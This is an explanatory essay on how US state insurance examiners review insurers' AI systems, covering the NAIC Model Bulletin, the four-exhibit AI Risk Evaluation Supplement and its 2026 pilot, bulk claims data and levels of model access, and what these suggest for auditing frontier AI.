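# What insurance examinations reveal about deployed AI systems, and what they suggest for auditing frontier AI

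## What an insurance examination is and why it reaches AI

An insurance examination is a review of an insurance company by a government regulator with legal power to demand the company's records. In the United States, the regulator is usually a state insurance department. Its examiners read claims, applications, complaints and internal policies, check whether the company followed the law, and write a report that is normally public. Many of the decisions they review now involve AI systems. Insurance law applies to a decision regardless of the tool used to make it, so the regulator's power to ask how an insurer reached a decision extends to any AI system involved.

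### State supervision and the NAIC

Each state has its own insurance department, headed by a commissioner, so an insurer that sells policies in twenty states answers to twenty departments. The departments coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), whose members are the regulators of the fifty states, the District of Columbia and five US territories. The NAIC drafts model laws, handbooks and standard data requests, which bind insurers only when a state gives them legal force. Washington State's commissioner did this by regulation. The *Procedures manuals* section of the Washington Administrative Code adopts the NAIC's examination handbook, procedures and data request, including later amendments. Missouri's examiners follow the same handbook unless the department's own regulations differ, according to Justia's *Missouri Code of State Regulations*.

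The arrangement has critics in Congress. Insurance Journal's *Insurance Regulators Defend State-Led Model in Reply to Warren* (2026) describes how the NAIC defended its supervision of Wall Street's influence over insurers and of insurers' bets on private credit. The dispute is mostly about solvency, meaning whether an insurer can pay what it owes. Financial examinations assess solvency, while market conduct examinations assess how an insurer treats its customers. Under Missouri's definitions, reproduced by the legal publisher Justia, the two are separate proceedings that may run at the same time.

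Before a targeted market conduct examination, department staff carry out market analysis, collecting filings, surveys and reports to find insurers that stand out. In Missouri they look for practices that "deviate significantly from the norm" or may put consumers at risk. This wording helps with AI because a model can produce an odd pattern of results well before anyone establishes that the pattern breaks a law.

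AI also makes the two examinations harder to separate. A faulty pricing model can overcharge some customers and undercharge others, leaving the insurer short of money. Regulators have drafted one set of AI questions, the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement, for both kinds of examiner. The American Council of Life Insurers, a trade association, asked for a clear division in a July 2026 letter to the NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026), arguing that the two examinations have different authorities and objectives. According to the NAIC group's minutes, one regulator had argued in December 2025 that financial risk and consumer harm are too closely linked to separate. A more practical reason for using a single tool, raised at the same meeting, was that regulators lacked the resources for two.

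### One examination from trigger to remedy

The National Council of Insurance Legislators (NCOIL), a body of state lawmakers, publishes a template statute that covers the whole sequence, the *Market Conduct Surveillance Model Law* (2006, amended 2020). The template is not itself in force anywhere, and state laws differ from it in detail. The account below follows its procedure, using an invented case.

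Suppose a health insurer installs a model that recommends which claims to deny, and complaints about denials then climb. Department analysts notice the rise against a baseline that they have built from filings, surveys and complaint data. They contact the insurer to go over the analysis. Next they consider milder steps, such as letters, interviews, written questions or a review of the company's policies, and the insurer gets a chance to fix the problem. If those steps don't suit the case, the commissioner may order a targeted examination, which covers a single line of business or a particular practice. A high ratio of confirmed complaints can justify one if it points to fraud or to a possible pattern of unfair practice. (A comprehensive examination needs no suspicion at all, but a department may conduct one only every three years.)

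The insurer gets at least 60 days' notice of the examination. The notice gives the reasons, the scope, a work plan and a budget, since the department may bill the insurer for the cost. The two sides meet 30 days before the examination starts. Examiners work as far as they can from documents and data at their own offices (a desk examination) before they visit the company. They have access to its books, records, employees and officers. An insurer that uses another firm's model must make sure examiners get the details of that model too. If the commissioner orders it, examiners can issue subpoenas and question staff under oath. In the invented case, they would select a set of denied claims and compare each one with the policy and the law.

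The examiner in charge ends the examination with an exit conference. The department then has 60 days to deliver a draft report, the insurer has 30 days to comment, the department has 30 days to settle the final text, and the insurer has 30 more to accept it or request a hearing. The commissioner holds the adopted report for another 30 days, then makes it public with any response from the insurer. Working papers and model details stay confidential. If everyone uses the full time, six months pass between the end of the examination and publication. An insurer can replace a model in that time, or receive a new version from its vendor, so the published findings may well describe a system the insurer no longer uses.

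Fines are one possible outcome, and under the NCOIL text the commissioner should be more lenient with insurers that find, report and repair their own faults. Regulators can also use voluntary compliance plans, cease-and-desist orders, restitution and consent orders, which the NAIC group lists in a question to insurers about past trouble with a model. A fine alone would do little about a model that denies valid claims. The insurer would have to change the system and pay the people it had wrongly refused.

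### Where insurers use AI

Insurers use AI in most parts of their business. Pricing models set rates from driving data or credit-based scores. Underwriting models help decide whether to accept an applicant and on what terms. AI systems sort incoming claims and estimate damage from photographs, and fraud models flag suspicious claims. Health insurers use AI in prior authorization, the decision whether to approve a treatment before the patient receives it. Insurers also use chatbots to answer customers.

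The NAIC group's August 2026 draft of the Supplement sorts these systems by how much of the decision they take over. A system supports a decision if it provides information without suggesting an answer. It augments the decision if it suggests an answer to the human who decides, and it automates the decision if no human intervenes. For a damaged car, software that pulls the repair history out of a stack of documents supports the adjuster's decision. Software that proposes a payment of $4,200 augments the decision, and software that sends the $4,200 itself automates it.

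The group's definition of "direct consumer impact" covers systems that augment or automate decisions, but not those that only support them. Yet a supporting system may still determine the outcome. A summary of a medical record doesn't suggest a decision, but if it omits the one sentence that favors the patient, it may settle the claim. In August 2026, Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, a firm that rates insurers' financial strength, raised a related question with the regulators about whether the human reviewer has enough information, time and authority to question the output rather than just accept it.

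Imsirovic also said that AI agents, which carry out a series of steps and can change things in other software, were mostly in early pilots at insurers, typically in low-stakes roles. The most consistent answer Imsirovic heard to questions about control was that a human is in the loop. Most of this came from conversation, and Imsirovic had not seen much documentation, so it is weak evidence of how the systems behave. An examiner is better placed than a rating analyst to find out, because an examiner can demand the records.

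### The 2023 Model Bulletin

In December 2023 the NAIC (2023) adopted a Model Bulletin on insurers' use of AI, which any state insurance department can issue under its own name. The bulletin mainly reminds insurers that decisions they make with AI must meet the laws that already apply to those decisions, including those on unfair trade practices and unfair discrimination. The NAIC also expects each insurer to keep a written program for the responsible use of AI, with stronger controls where consumers stand to lose more. The insurer assesses that risk itself, so it is the first to judge which of its systems deserve scrutiny, but a department may ask about any model, whether or not the written program covers it. The bulletin lists many items that examiners may request, from model inventories to vendor contracts.

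As of May 1, 2026, 24 states and the District of Columbia had adopted the bulletin, according to the NAIC (2026) adoption list. (A speaker's figure of 25 states in the NAIC group's June 2026 minutes presumably counts the District.) California, Colorado, New York and Texas have their own rules or guidance. The other 22 states have neither, but their insurers still have duties under state statutes on claims, rates and trade practices. A bulletin mainly gives insurers advance notice of what the department expects and may ask to see.

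### One act or a general practice

An insurer can break some of those statutes with a single act. The NAIC's bulletin summarizes the model rating law as requiring that property and casualty rates not be excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory, whatever method the insurer used to develop them. This standard does not depend on frequency, so one pricing model that charges two groups different rates for the same risk would violate it.

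Claims rules usually work differently. Under the Kansas Insurance Department's *Unfair Claims Settlement Practices Model Regulation*, a breach of the minimum standards counts as an unfair practice only if the insurer commits it often enough "to indicate a general business practice". The NAIC's model claims act includes that test, but an insurer also violates the act if it acts flagrantly and in conscious disregard of the law, even once. When Claims Journal (2011) described the act's penalties, only a few states had adopted the conscious-disregard standard, and the model act capped fines for violations without aggravating circumstances at $1,000 each and $100,000 in total. After a hundred violations fined at the maximum, further violations add nothing to the total, which can weaken the deterrent when software handles thousands of claims.

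Examiners define "often enough" with a tolerance, the error rate above which they treat errors as a practice. This works fairly well for a conventional claims model. A clerk's mistake may be isolated, but a fixed rule inside a model applies to every claim that meets its conditions, so one bad denial is a reason to expect more. A tolerance works badly for chatbots, because a chatbot might mislead one customer in a thousand about coverage, in different words each time. NCOIL's model law discourages departments from focusing on infrequent or unintentional random errors that cause no consumer harm, and scattered false answers could look like such errors until someone traces what happened to the customers.

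Conscious disregard is also hard to prove when a model makes the error. An examiner cannot show that the model knew it was breaking the law, so they need evidence of who at the insurer saw the error, when they saw it, and whether they left the system running. Internal messages, test results and incident logs might provide that evidence, but a sample of claims will not.

### Examination, audit and testing before release

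An examination differs from other kinds of review mainly in that the regulator can compel the company to give access. A third-party audit is done by a body that is neither the company nor the regulator, and that body needs agreement to get access. In the Model Bulletin, the NAIC suggests that insurers include audit rights in their contracts with AI vendors "where appropriate and available", which allows for vendors that refuse. Imsirovic told regulators that testing rights and notice of important updates can be hard to obtain from vendors. Insurers may pay for both audits and examinations, so who pays is not a reliable way to distinguish them.

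Insurers also audit themselves, but under the NCOIL model law nobody, not even an examiner, can force them to disclose the documents of a voluntary compliance audit. The legislators wanted to encourage insurers to look for their own faults, which they will do more readily if the findings stay private. As a result, an examiner may have no right to see the best account of what went wrong with an AI model.

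Testing before release means running a system on chosen inputs before customers depend on it. This can prevent harm, whereas an examination prompted by complaints begins after some harm has occurred. But the tester has to guess how people will use the system and what setting it will run in. One validation method in the bulletin addresses part of this problem by having the insurer compare the model's performance on unseen data during development with its performance after launch.

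Imsirovic gave the working group a more striking example. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran frontier models on multistep cyberattack scenarios and raised their limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the units of text models process. Performance improved by 59% without retraining. A reviewer who had approved those models at the lower limit would have approved a weaker system than a user with more money could run. Imsirovic concluded that approving a model may not be the same as approving its deployment, which seems right. This difference is also the best argument for examining systems in use, even after careful testing.

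What such a review can find depends on how much access the examiner has to the company. With only the written AI program, an examiner can learn that the insurer prohibits wrongful denials. With a file, the full record of one decision, the examiner can find a claim that the model denied contrary to the insurance policy's terms. A gap in denial rates between two groups may be detectable only across thousands of decisions, and tracing it to a vendor's update requires the model's version history. Insurance examiners must work out which harmful behaviors each level of access makes visible, and they do so with legal powers, under deadlines, and for AI systems in daily use. Auditors of frontier AI face the same problem when they review a most-capable general-purpose model that the public, businesses or its own developer already use.

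## How examiners obtain documents about an insurer's AI

An examiner usually begins with the insurer's written AI program, list of models, test reports and answers to the department's questions. General examination statutes give examiners the power to demand these documents. Regulators have also worked through the NAIC to draft a standard set of questions about AI, which twelve states tried on insurers in 2026.

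### The power to demand records

The NAIC's Model Law on Examinations, which many states have enacted with few changes, requires a company and its officers, directors and agents to give examiners free access to its books, accounts, documents and computer records. Examiners can therefore ask for a model's log just as they can ask for a paper claim file. If someone ignores an examiner's subpoena, the commissioner can ask a court to enforce it. The commissioner may also examine any other person whose business is material to the examination, which, as written, could include a model's vendor.

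Pennsylvania has these provisions in its Insurance Department Act, and its examiners cite them in both market conduct and financial examinations. If a company refuses to submit to an examination, or to comply with an examiner's reasonable written request, the department can suspend its license or decline to renew it. This is a heavier threat than most fines because an insurer cannot sell policies without a license. But a department is unlikely to suspend an insurer's license over a small dispute, such as one missing test report, so insurers have room to negotiate how much detail a reasonable request covers.

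An examiner trained on claim files may not be able to evaluate a validation report for a claims model. The model law lets the commissioner hire lawyers, actuaries, accountants and other specialists as examiners. The department chooses and instructs them, at the insurer's expense. Examiners cannot have a financial interest in the company they examine, but the commissioner may hire independent professionals who sometimes work for insurers. This exception is hard to avoid where experts are scarce, but it means a consultant could be judging AI policies similar to those they wrote for insurers a year earlier.

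Examiners' working papers are confidential under the model law, and private litigants cannot subpoena them from the department. Regulators may share them with other states and with law enforcement agencies that agree to keep them confidential. The NAIC's separate Market Conduct Surveillance Model Law gives similar protection to material that a department collects in market analysis, before any examination begins. These protections make insurers more willing to hand over sensitive test results, but they also prevent anyone outside the department from checking whether the examiners understood what they received.

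### The four exhibits

The NAIC first called its questions on AI the AI Systems Evaluation Tool. According to PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance*, regulators renamed them the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement to reduce confusion about their purpose, since they are neither a certification program nor a new law. The supplement consists of four questionnaires, called exhibits, which a department can adapt to each examination. Version 3.0 appeared in February 2026 with the plan for the NAIC's *AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot* (2026). Version 5.0, the NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Evaluation Supplement*, followed at the end of August, after several months of trials.

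In Exhibit A, the insurer reports how many AI systems it uses in each part of its business, from marketing and underwriting to claims, prior authorization and reinsurance. Under version 3.0, it also reported how many models had a direct consumer impact, how many had a material financial impact and how many were less than a year old. Under version 5.0, it divides the consumer and financial models by type: generalized linear models (GLMs), generative or agentic models, and all others. GLMs are regression models that insurers have used to set rates for decades. The breakdown lets regulators see whether an insurer's AI consists of these familiar rating formulas or of newer systems that write text and take actions.

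An examiner can use a count of an insurer's AI models to decide where to look, but not to identify a harmful decision. If complaints about denials rose in the spring and the insurer reports two new generative models in claims since January, the examiner can look at those models next. The totals mean little on their own, because one model may process a million claims and another a hundred. The National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies (NAMIC) pointed out that a model with several uses would also be counted several times. Instead of counts, NAMIC and Julie Lederer of Missouri's department suggested letting insurers indicate whether they use AI in each area.

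Exhibit B covers governance, meaning who is responsible for AI at the company and what rules they follow. It comes as a set of open questions or as a checklist. Regulators made the open questions more specific after the trials. An insurer describing models that affect consumers should now include whether a human is in the loop, how staff find and resolve errors, and whether the company cut staff when it installed the system. The last item is useful because if an insurer halves its claims staff while the number of claims stays the same, each remaining adjuster has half as much time per claim. That is enough only if the model saves that much work. The insurer must also disclose whether the people who validate a model are independent of those who built it.

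In the checklist, the insurer gives the name and page number of the document that covers each point. NAIC staff explain in their summary of changes to the *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* that this lets regulators connect the answers to the documents. Exhibit B can show an examiner that a company lacks a rule, such as a procedure for tracking complaints about its AI, but not that staff ignore a rule the company does have.

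Exhibit C is the first exhibit about individual models. It covers the models in use that the insurer rates as high risk. The insurer gives each model's name, version, purpose and developer, describes its risks and limits, and explains how staff tested it before release and monitor it now. It also lists any regulatory action over the model. Version 5.0 splits risks and limitations, which shared one line in February, into separate questions and adds a question on whether the insurer can modify a model it bought. The dates of the current version's release and the last test may be the most revealing fields. If the current version went live in June and the last test took place in March, the insurer is running a version it has not tested.

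Exhibit D covers data. Version 5.0 lists 25 kinds, including age, income, driving behavior, medical records, voice analysis and social media. For each kind that goes into a model, the insurer states how the model uses it and whether it came from inside the company or from a vendor. The row for requests for reasonable accommodations or policy changes is new since February. An examiner who sees ZIP codes or credit-based scores in a pricing model has a reason to check for unfair discrimination, since either can be a proxy for race. The exhibit doesn't include the model's results, so the examiner can't tell from it whether the model does discriminate. Commenters told the NAIC that insurers cannot trace the training data of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most chatbots. An insurer using one may therefore have to leave much of the form blank.

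### Who decides what is high risk

The weakest point in this design is the step from Exhibit A to Exhibit C, because the insurer sets the criteria for high risk and applies them to its own models. For example, an insurer might give a low risk rating to a model that sorts incoming claims into those it pays quickly and those it investigates, because the model never denies a claim. Customers whose claims are investigated may still wait weeks longer, and some may give up. Under the February draft, the examiner could have seen this model only as part of a number in the claims row of Exhibit A, without its name.

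In November 2025, a regulator named Mathis told the working group that the inquiries follow from company assessments and that regulators can always ask for more information to understand those assessments (NAIC 2025, minutes). Regulators do have the legal power to ask, but an examiner has to suspect that something is missing before using it. The February draft mentioned a list of the insurer's models only as something regulators "may request" if they did not already have it.

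Version 5.0 closes much of this gap. Exhibit A now has a second part with a standing request for an inventory of models in the business areas under review. The inventory lists each model's use, its effects on consumers and on the company's finances, and the risk level the insurer assigned. The claims-sorting model would appear by name, with its low rating next to a description of what it does, and an examiner could challenge the rating. The insurer must also supply the documents that explain how it assesses risk.

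The rating should now reflect inherent risk, which is the risk before controls. One item in the February checklist concerned residual risk, which is the risk that remains after controls. For example, if a nurse reviews every denial that a model recommends, the insurer can rate the residual risk as low by assuming that the nurse catches the errors, but the examiner needs to test that assumption. A rating of inherent risk doesn't count the nurse's review, so the model should be rated high risk and reach Exhibit C.

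Other changes in version 5.0 work against this improvement. The NAIC took its new definition of inherent risk from financial examinations, so it covers economic loss and inaccurate financial reporting but does not mention harm to consumers. Staff also deleted the definition of "Degree of Potential Harm to Consumers". Under version 5.0, insurers should consider materiality when they judge a model's risk. Materiality is defined as a dollar amount that would influence an examiner's view of the insurer's financial position. Suppose a model wrongly denies 3,000 claims worth $400 each. The customers lose $1.2 million in total, but an insurer with a threshold of $5 million could treat the model as immaterial. Regulators may set the threshold themselves. In a market conduct examination, they should either do so or drop the threshold for any model that affects consumers.

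Another loophole is that the definition of an adverse consumer outcome covers only decisions that harm a consumer in violation of insurance standards. NAMIC argued that regulators must have meant to include outcomes such as a nonrenewal that hurts a customer but breaks no rule. The wording remained in version 5.0. An insurer that believes its model is lawful can therefore conclude that the model poses no risk of an adverse outcome, even though the examination is supposed to establish whether the model is lawful.

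Ratings also go out of date, so an insurer could have rated a tool honestly at the start and still have the wrong rating today. Michael David Ruiz of Deloitte told regulators in June 2026 that insurers treat the first risk rating as a "building permit" for a model's development and continued operation. According to the NAIC minutes of the August meeting, Edin Imsirovic of AM Best described how a tool's use can expand after a successful trial. More employees start using it, they use it for more purposes, and the company notices only later that the process around it never caught up.

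An examiner can test the ratings with little work by picking a few models that the insurer rates as low risk, especially in claims and underwriting, and requesting the full Exhibit C answers for them. Imsirovic offered five factors that the examiner could use to rate these models independently: how important the decision is, how much the system does on its own, whether the company can explain its results, how fast it can change, and how far the insurer depends on a third party. The examiner can also compare the inventory with the insurer's payments to software vendors to help find models missing from it. If the examiner's ratings differ from the insurer's in several cases, the insurer's risk assessment is unreliable, and there is little reason to trust its other low ratings.

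### Objections from industry and replies

Insurers' trade groups objected to the Supplement from the start, mainly over its burden, scope and confidentiality. In *AI Systems Evaluation Tool 2.0* (2025), a December letter on the draft, the American Council of Life Insurers (ACLI) proposed that regulators begin with Exhibit A alone, request Exhibit C in limited cases and drop Exhibit D. ACLI also wanted regulators to accept answers that an insurer had given any state in the past twelve months. Regulators kept all four exhibits. Miguel Romero of the NAIC's staff explained in February 2026 that they were not ready to remove C and D before testing them, according to the NAIC (2026) minutes. They compromised on earlier answers, which a department "may accept" under version 5.0 if they are still current.

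The argument over scope was partly about what counts as AI. ACLI's edits would have excluded algorithms that do not make autonomous decisions. Read strictly, that would exclude every model that recommends a denial but leaves the final decision to an employee, which is probably how many of the most consequential systems work. NAMIC wanted GLMs and other predictive models left out. Mary Block of Vermont replied that the pilot would help show whether to narrow the scope, and version 5.0 still includes GLMs, with guidance that they too can cause unfair discrimination. Colton Schulz of North Dakota thought the discussion was getting lost in details and that examiners should audit a model's inputs and outputs in the context of its use, whatever the model is called. This seems the better approach, because a wrong price affects the customer the same way whichever technique produced it.

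Regulators did narrow the Supplement in other places. Version 5.0 no longer includes the Exhibit A rows for legal and compliance work and for services to insurance agents, or the questions about "indirect" effects on consumers. Insurers had a reasonable case against those questions, since almost any office software affects customers indirectly.

Some insurers feared that examiners' questions would be treated as requirements. A member of the American Property Casualty Insurance Association (APCIA) complained that asking how a company tests its vendors' systems implies that the law requires such tests. In response, Version 5.0 includes a statement that Exhibit B creates no new requirements. Regulators also changed "ensure" to "evaluate" in several checklist items. This is fairer to insurers where no law requires a result, but it makes their answers less informative, because a company can evaluate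 a risk without reducing it.

Another APCIA member objected that the questions about customer complaints were broad and unhelpful, because several people at the company had found it difficult to trace complaints back to AI systems. Examiners should see that difficulty as a reason to ask about complaints, since an insurer that can't connect them to its models has no good way to learn from its customers that a model is failing.

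ACLI wanted the Supplement to name the model laws whose confidentiality protections would apply. Regulators preferred confidentiality to depend on the authority a state uses to make the request. An insurer's protection may therefore differ between a formal examination and a survey, even when the questions are the same, so the insurer has good reason to ask which statute the department is relying on. Insurers also worried that naming their vendors would breach their contracts. Block left that for each company to discuss with its examiners.

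Consumer representatives thought the questions missed how people are harmed. Eric Ellsworth, who represents consumers at the NAIC, doubted that anyone can cleanly separate systems that augment a decision from those that automate it. According to the NAIC minutes of the June 2026 meeting, he described a "nobody home" problem, in which a customer's case passes through several systems and vendors and no employee understands enough of the process to fix a mistake. This could happen even if each model had a sound Exhibit C. Mary Jane Wilson-Bilik, a lawyer at Eversheds Sutherland, answered that a Colorado law requires companies to designate a trained person who can override important automated decisions. Version 5.0 has no question about whether such a person exists, though an examiner could easily add one.

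*Switching Sides* (Hilton, October 2025) reported that advocates found the NAIC's work on AI "devoid of any guidance", and that critics saw it as a sign that the association is close to the industry. The Supplement only partly addresses these criticisms, because it gives examiners questions to ask but no standard for judging the answers.

### The 2026 pilot

The pilot began in March 2026 with twelve volunteer states: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. ACLI had asked that participation be voluntary for insurers and that regulators promise not to punish companies over what they found. Nathan Houdek, the Wisconsin commissioner who chairs the working group, said in February that participation would probably not be voluntary for the companies that states selected. Each state would decide for itself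 whether to impose penalties. In Mondaq's article *What to Do if You Receive a NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool*, lawyers advised insurers to treat a request as if it were an early examination, since their answers might influence what regulators examined later.

The number of insurers that took part is less clear. Hilton reported from a December 2025 meeting that ten insurance companies would participate (*NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*). The NAIC's plan two months later listed ten states, so the ten may have been states rather than companies.

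The NAIC's *Meeting Summary Report* (2026) and meeting minutes show that some states added the questions to market conduct or financial examinations they had already planned, while others sent them as a separate questionnaire. By June 1, three months into the seven-month trial, some departments were reviewing answers to Exhibits A and B, and others had sent nothing because they were waiting for an examination to start. At least one had reached Exhibit C, which covers individual models, but few had got that far.

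Regulators were pleased with the pilot. The states met almost weekly, and Nicole Crockett of Florida said their continued engagement and collaboration made it effective. Coral Manning of Wisconsin reported that states could tailor the questions to individual companies, but that the definitions, the treatment of materiality and the requests in Exhibit A needed improvement. Lindsey Stephani of NAMIC said insurers raised similar points and wanted a narrower scope. The NAIC surveyed the participating companies until the end of September.

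None of this shows that examiners can find harmful models by asking these questions. The NAIC planned to use the pilot to learn whether the questions help insurers explain their governance and help regulators understand it, to improve the questions, and to identify training needs. It did not plan to test whether the questions detect harmful or misclassified models, so the pilot could meet the NAIC's objectives without uncovering any bad decisions. A stronger trial would have sent the exhibits to insurers whose models were known to have caused violations, and checked whether examiners could detect a problem from the answers alone.

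Version 6.0 was scheduled for October, and a vote on version 7.0 for the NAIC's Fall National Meeting. The agenda, *2026 Fall National Meeting* (2026), lists the meeting in Dallas in November 2026. Whether regulators adopted the Supplement there is unconfirmed, so version 5.0 is best read as a draft. Adoption would have a limited effect, because Houdek had described the plan as voluntary use by states in 2027, and a department with examination powers can ask the same questions without a vote. Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026) reports that California's department was already gathering information on its own that November.

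### A written policy and a working control

Most of what an insurer submits under the Supplement is its own description of its controls. Imsirovic warned regulators in August that two companies with the same policy can have very different governance in practice, and that a monitoring dashboard is weak evidence if it never leads to a change. The useful evidence is a record of something that happened. The table builds on Imsirovic's examples.

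| Control | What a written policy establishes | What would show that it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Staff watch the model for declining accuracy | A dated alert, and the new threshold, restriction or extra review that followed |
| Human review | An adjuster checks every recommended denial | Cases in which an adjuster rejected the recommendation and the customer was paid |
| Vendor updates | The insurer retests a model after each update | The vendor's notice, the test of the new version, and the decision to keep it or go back |
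| Limits on an AI agent | The agent cannot make large payments | Logs of blocked attempts, and a test in which staff stopped the agent and reversed its actions |

Examiners still have to interpret the records they obtain. Suppose a model recommends 5,000 denials in three months and adjusters approve all of them. The model may have been right every time, or the adjusters may have stopped reading the files. The software's time stamps can help the examiner tell which. If adjusters typically spent twelve seconds on a thirty-page file, they did not meaningfully review it. If they had instead overturned 200 of the recommendations (4%), the examiner would know that some adjusters were paying attention, but not how many wrong denials they missed.

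Some controls leave no record because nobody has needed them. An insurer may never have had to shut down an AI agent in an emergency, for example, so the examiner should ask for a drill to test whether the shutdown works. Block suggested treating an agent's failure like any other event in a disaster recovery plan, such as the sudden loss of a key employee. Gennady Stolyarov of Nevada asked in June whether insurers run agents in test environments where the agents cannot permanently alter anything and a human must approve each result. Ruiz had not yet seen a seamless version of this in practice. An insurer that describes such an arrangement in Exhibit B should therefore expect a request to demonstrate it.

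The simplest improvement to the Supplement would be to ask, after every answer about a control, for the most recent case in which that control changed an outcome, with the date and the documents. An insurer with working controls could usually answer in an afternoon, while one with only a policy would have to admit that it has no such case, and the examiner would then know which decisions to check first.

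## How examiners obtain data and model artifacts

To find out how a model affected customers, an examiner needs records of individual decisions as well as the insurer's written answers, and sometimes needs access to the model itself. Insurance departments have a standard way to collect decision records in bulk, and their rate specialists study the formulas inside pricing models. Under the NAIC's drafts, examiners ask for much less information about models that help decide claims. The hardest models to examine belong to outside vendors, which may not show them even to the insurers that use them.

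### Decision records in bulk

An examiner who wants to study 60,000 denied claims asks the insurer to export them from its claims system as a data extract, with one row for each claim. If every state designed its own extract, an insurer in twenty states might need twenty export programs. States can avoid this by using the NAIC's Standard Data Request. Under the Washington Administrative Code, an examination uses the version in effect when the department starts its work, so a later revision does not change the columns partway through.

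For health claims, useful columns include the claim number, the dates on which the insurer received, decided and paid the claim, the amounts billed and paid, and codes for the outcome and the reason. An examiner can use the dates to calculate how long the insurer took to process each claim and list every claim that missed a legal deadline, without opening any claim files.

Those columns don't show whether a model was involved. The NAIC's Supplement collects each model's name and version, but not which model processed each claim. An examiner should ask for extra columns with the name and version of any model that processed the claim, the model's output, and the employee who made the final decision. The decision date alone can't always identify the version, because an insurer may try a new version on a small share of claims before using it for the rest.

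Much of the explanation for a decision is in free text. The code for "not medically necessary" looks the same whether a nurse spent half an hour on the records or an adjuster accepted a recommendation unread. The adjuster's note, which might read "no therapy documented per tool, deny", is much more informative. Chatbot conversations consist entirely of free text, as do the summaries written by systems that support a decision without suggesting one. An examiner who requests only coded columns will miss those systems altogether.

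Some decisions leave no notes because no employee handled them. Jim DeMarco of Microsoft told regulators that the first insurance claim processed solely by AI was for a stolen bicycle in the United Kingdom in 2023 and took two seconds (NAIC, *Innovation, Cybersecurity, and Technology (H) Committee Aug. 14, 2026, Minutes*, 2026). The system's log is the only record of how a claim like that was decided. If the log omits the reasons, the examiner cannot recover them by interviewing an adjuster.

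Claims systems can also hide errors by overwriting a claim's earlier status. Suppose a model wrongly denies a claim in March, the customer appeals, and the insurer pays in May. An extract from September may list the claim as paid, with no trace of the denial, although the customer waited two months for the money. The examiner should ask for the history of each claim, with a row for every change of status.

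### Checking the data for gaps

Before analyzing an extract, an examiner has to check that it includes every claim it should. One way is to compare it with totals the company has already reported. Health insurers report such totals to regulators in the Market Conduct Annual Statement. The NAIC's *Health Market Conduct Annual Statement Data Call & Definitions* (2025) covers the number of claims received from providers inside and outside the insurer's network. It also covers how many in-network claims the insurer denied, how long the denials took, and how many claims it turned away for particular reasons, such as coding errors or missing prior authorization.

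Suppose an insurer's statement lists 9,400 in-network claims under coding errors, but the extract for the same year has only 7,100. The statement counts claims that the insurer "denied, rejected or returned", so the other 2,300 may be rejected or returned claims that were left out of an extract of denials. Software that returns badly coded claims before the main system registers them would produce this gap. If that software uses AI, the examiner has found a model whose decisions were missing from the data.

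The statement also divides in-network denials into four time bands: up to 30 days, 31 to 60, 61 to 90, and more than 90. The examiner can recalculate these counts from the dates in the extract. If the insurer reported 300 denials after more than 90 days and the extract contains 900, at least one figure is wrong, and the error may have made the insurer look faster than it was.

The insurer may have produced both the statement and the extract from the same database, so a match between them doesn't rule out errors in that database. The department's own complaint records are a better check because they come from customers. Every denied claim that a customer complained about should appear in the extract, and if several are missing, the extract is incomplete. For an AI system, the vendor's invoices can serve the same purpose. If the vendor billed for 212,000 uses of a model and the insurer's log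 contains 198,000, the insurer needs to account for the other 14,000. Some may be tests or repeated attempts, but the insurer should be able to identify which.

These comparisons find missing rows. To find false ones, the examiner chooses rows from the extract and asks for the original documents. An insurer's mailroom might have stamped a claim on March 2, while the extract lists it as received on March 9. The insurer would then appear to have decided the claim a week faster than it did, and any deadline calculated from that date would also be off by a week. With AI systems, the examiner should also check that the recommendation in the extract matches the one in the model's log.

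### Levels of access to a model

How much an examiner can learn about a model depends on whether the insurer supplies a description, test reports, logs, the ability to submit new cases, or the model's code, weights and training data. In a hypothetical example, a health insurer uses a model that recommends denying claims for spinal scans unless the patient has already tried physical therapy. Without the insurer's knowledge, the software leaves the field for previous treatment blank when therapy records arrive by fax, and the model treats a blank as "no treatment".

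From a description, the examiner would learn that the model considers previous treatment, which is true and sounds reasonable. The examiner could also check whether the stated purpose is lawful and whether any listed input is prohibited. But the examiner wouldn't find the fault, because the insurer can't describe one it doesn't know about. Most of Exhibits C and D consists of descriptions like this.

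Test reports contain results as well as intentions. If nurses agreed with the model on 94% of 5,000 test claims, the examiner can conclude that the insurer tested the model and that it usually agreed with the nurses on those claims. But if the test claims all came from hospitals that send electronic records, the test included no faxes and could not have detected the fault. The examiner should therefore ask how the insurer chose the test claims, and request the 300 claims on which the nurses and the model disagreed, along with the summary. Regulators do use this level of access, but in Exhibit C the NAIC asks for a discussion of the tests, not claim-by-claim results.

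Logs of real inputs and outputs would give the examiner the first sign of trouble. In this example, the treatment field is blank in 1,100 of 3,000 denied claims (37%) but in 90 of 9,000 approved ones (1%). This doesn't prove that the model made a mistake, since patients with a blank field may have had no therapy. The examiner can find out by opening some of the 1,100 files and looking for therapy records among the faxes. Departments can demand such logs, but the Supplement has no standing request for them.

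An examiner who can submit new cases can test for the cause directly. They take a denied claim, replace the blank with "six weeks of physical therapy", and change nothing else. The model now recommends approval. When they replace the blank with "none", the score is the same as before. These two runs show that, for this claim, the model treats a missing record the same way as missing treatment. Repeating them on a few hundred claims would show how often the blank decides the outcome. A generative model may answer the same claim differently each time, so the examiner has to run each version repeatedly and compare denial rates.

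The insurer controls the system during such a test, so the examiner should first rerun some claims from the log. If the outputs don't match the logged ones, the system under test may not be the one that customers faced. Unlike logs, new cases reveal only what the examiner thinks to try. Few people would think to test a blank field without first seeing the pattern in the logs.

The Supplement doesn't ask insurers to run cases supplied by an examiner. An insurer could object that the department's power covers only existing records, not the results of a new run. The department could reply that this is a reasonable request made as part of an examination, and that an insurer in Pennsylvania risks its license by refusing such a request. The department's position seems stronger, at least where the insurer can run the cases on a test system at little cost.

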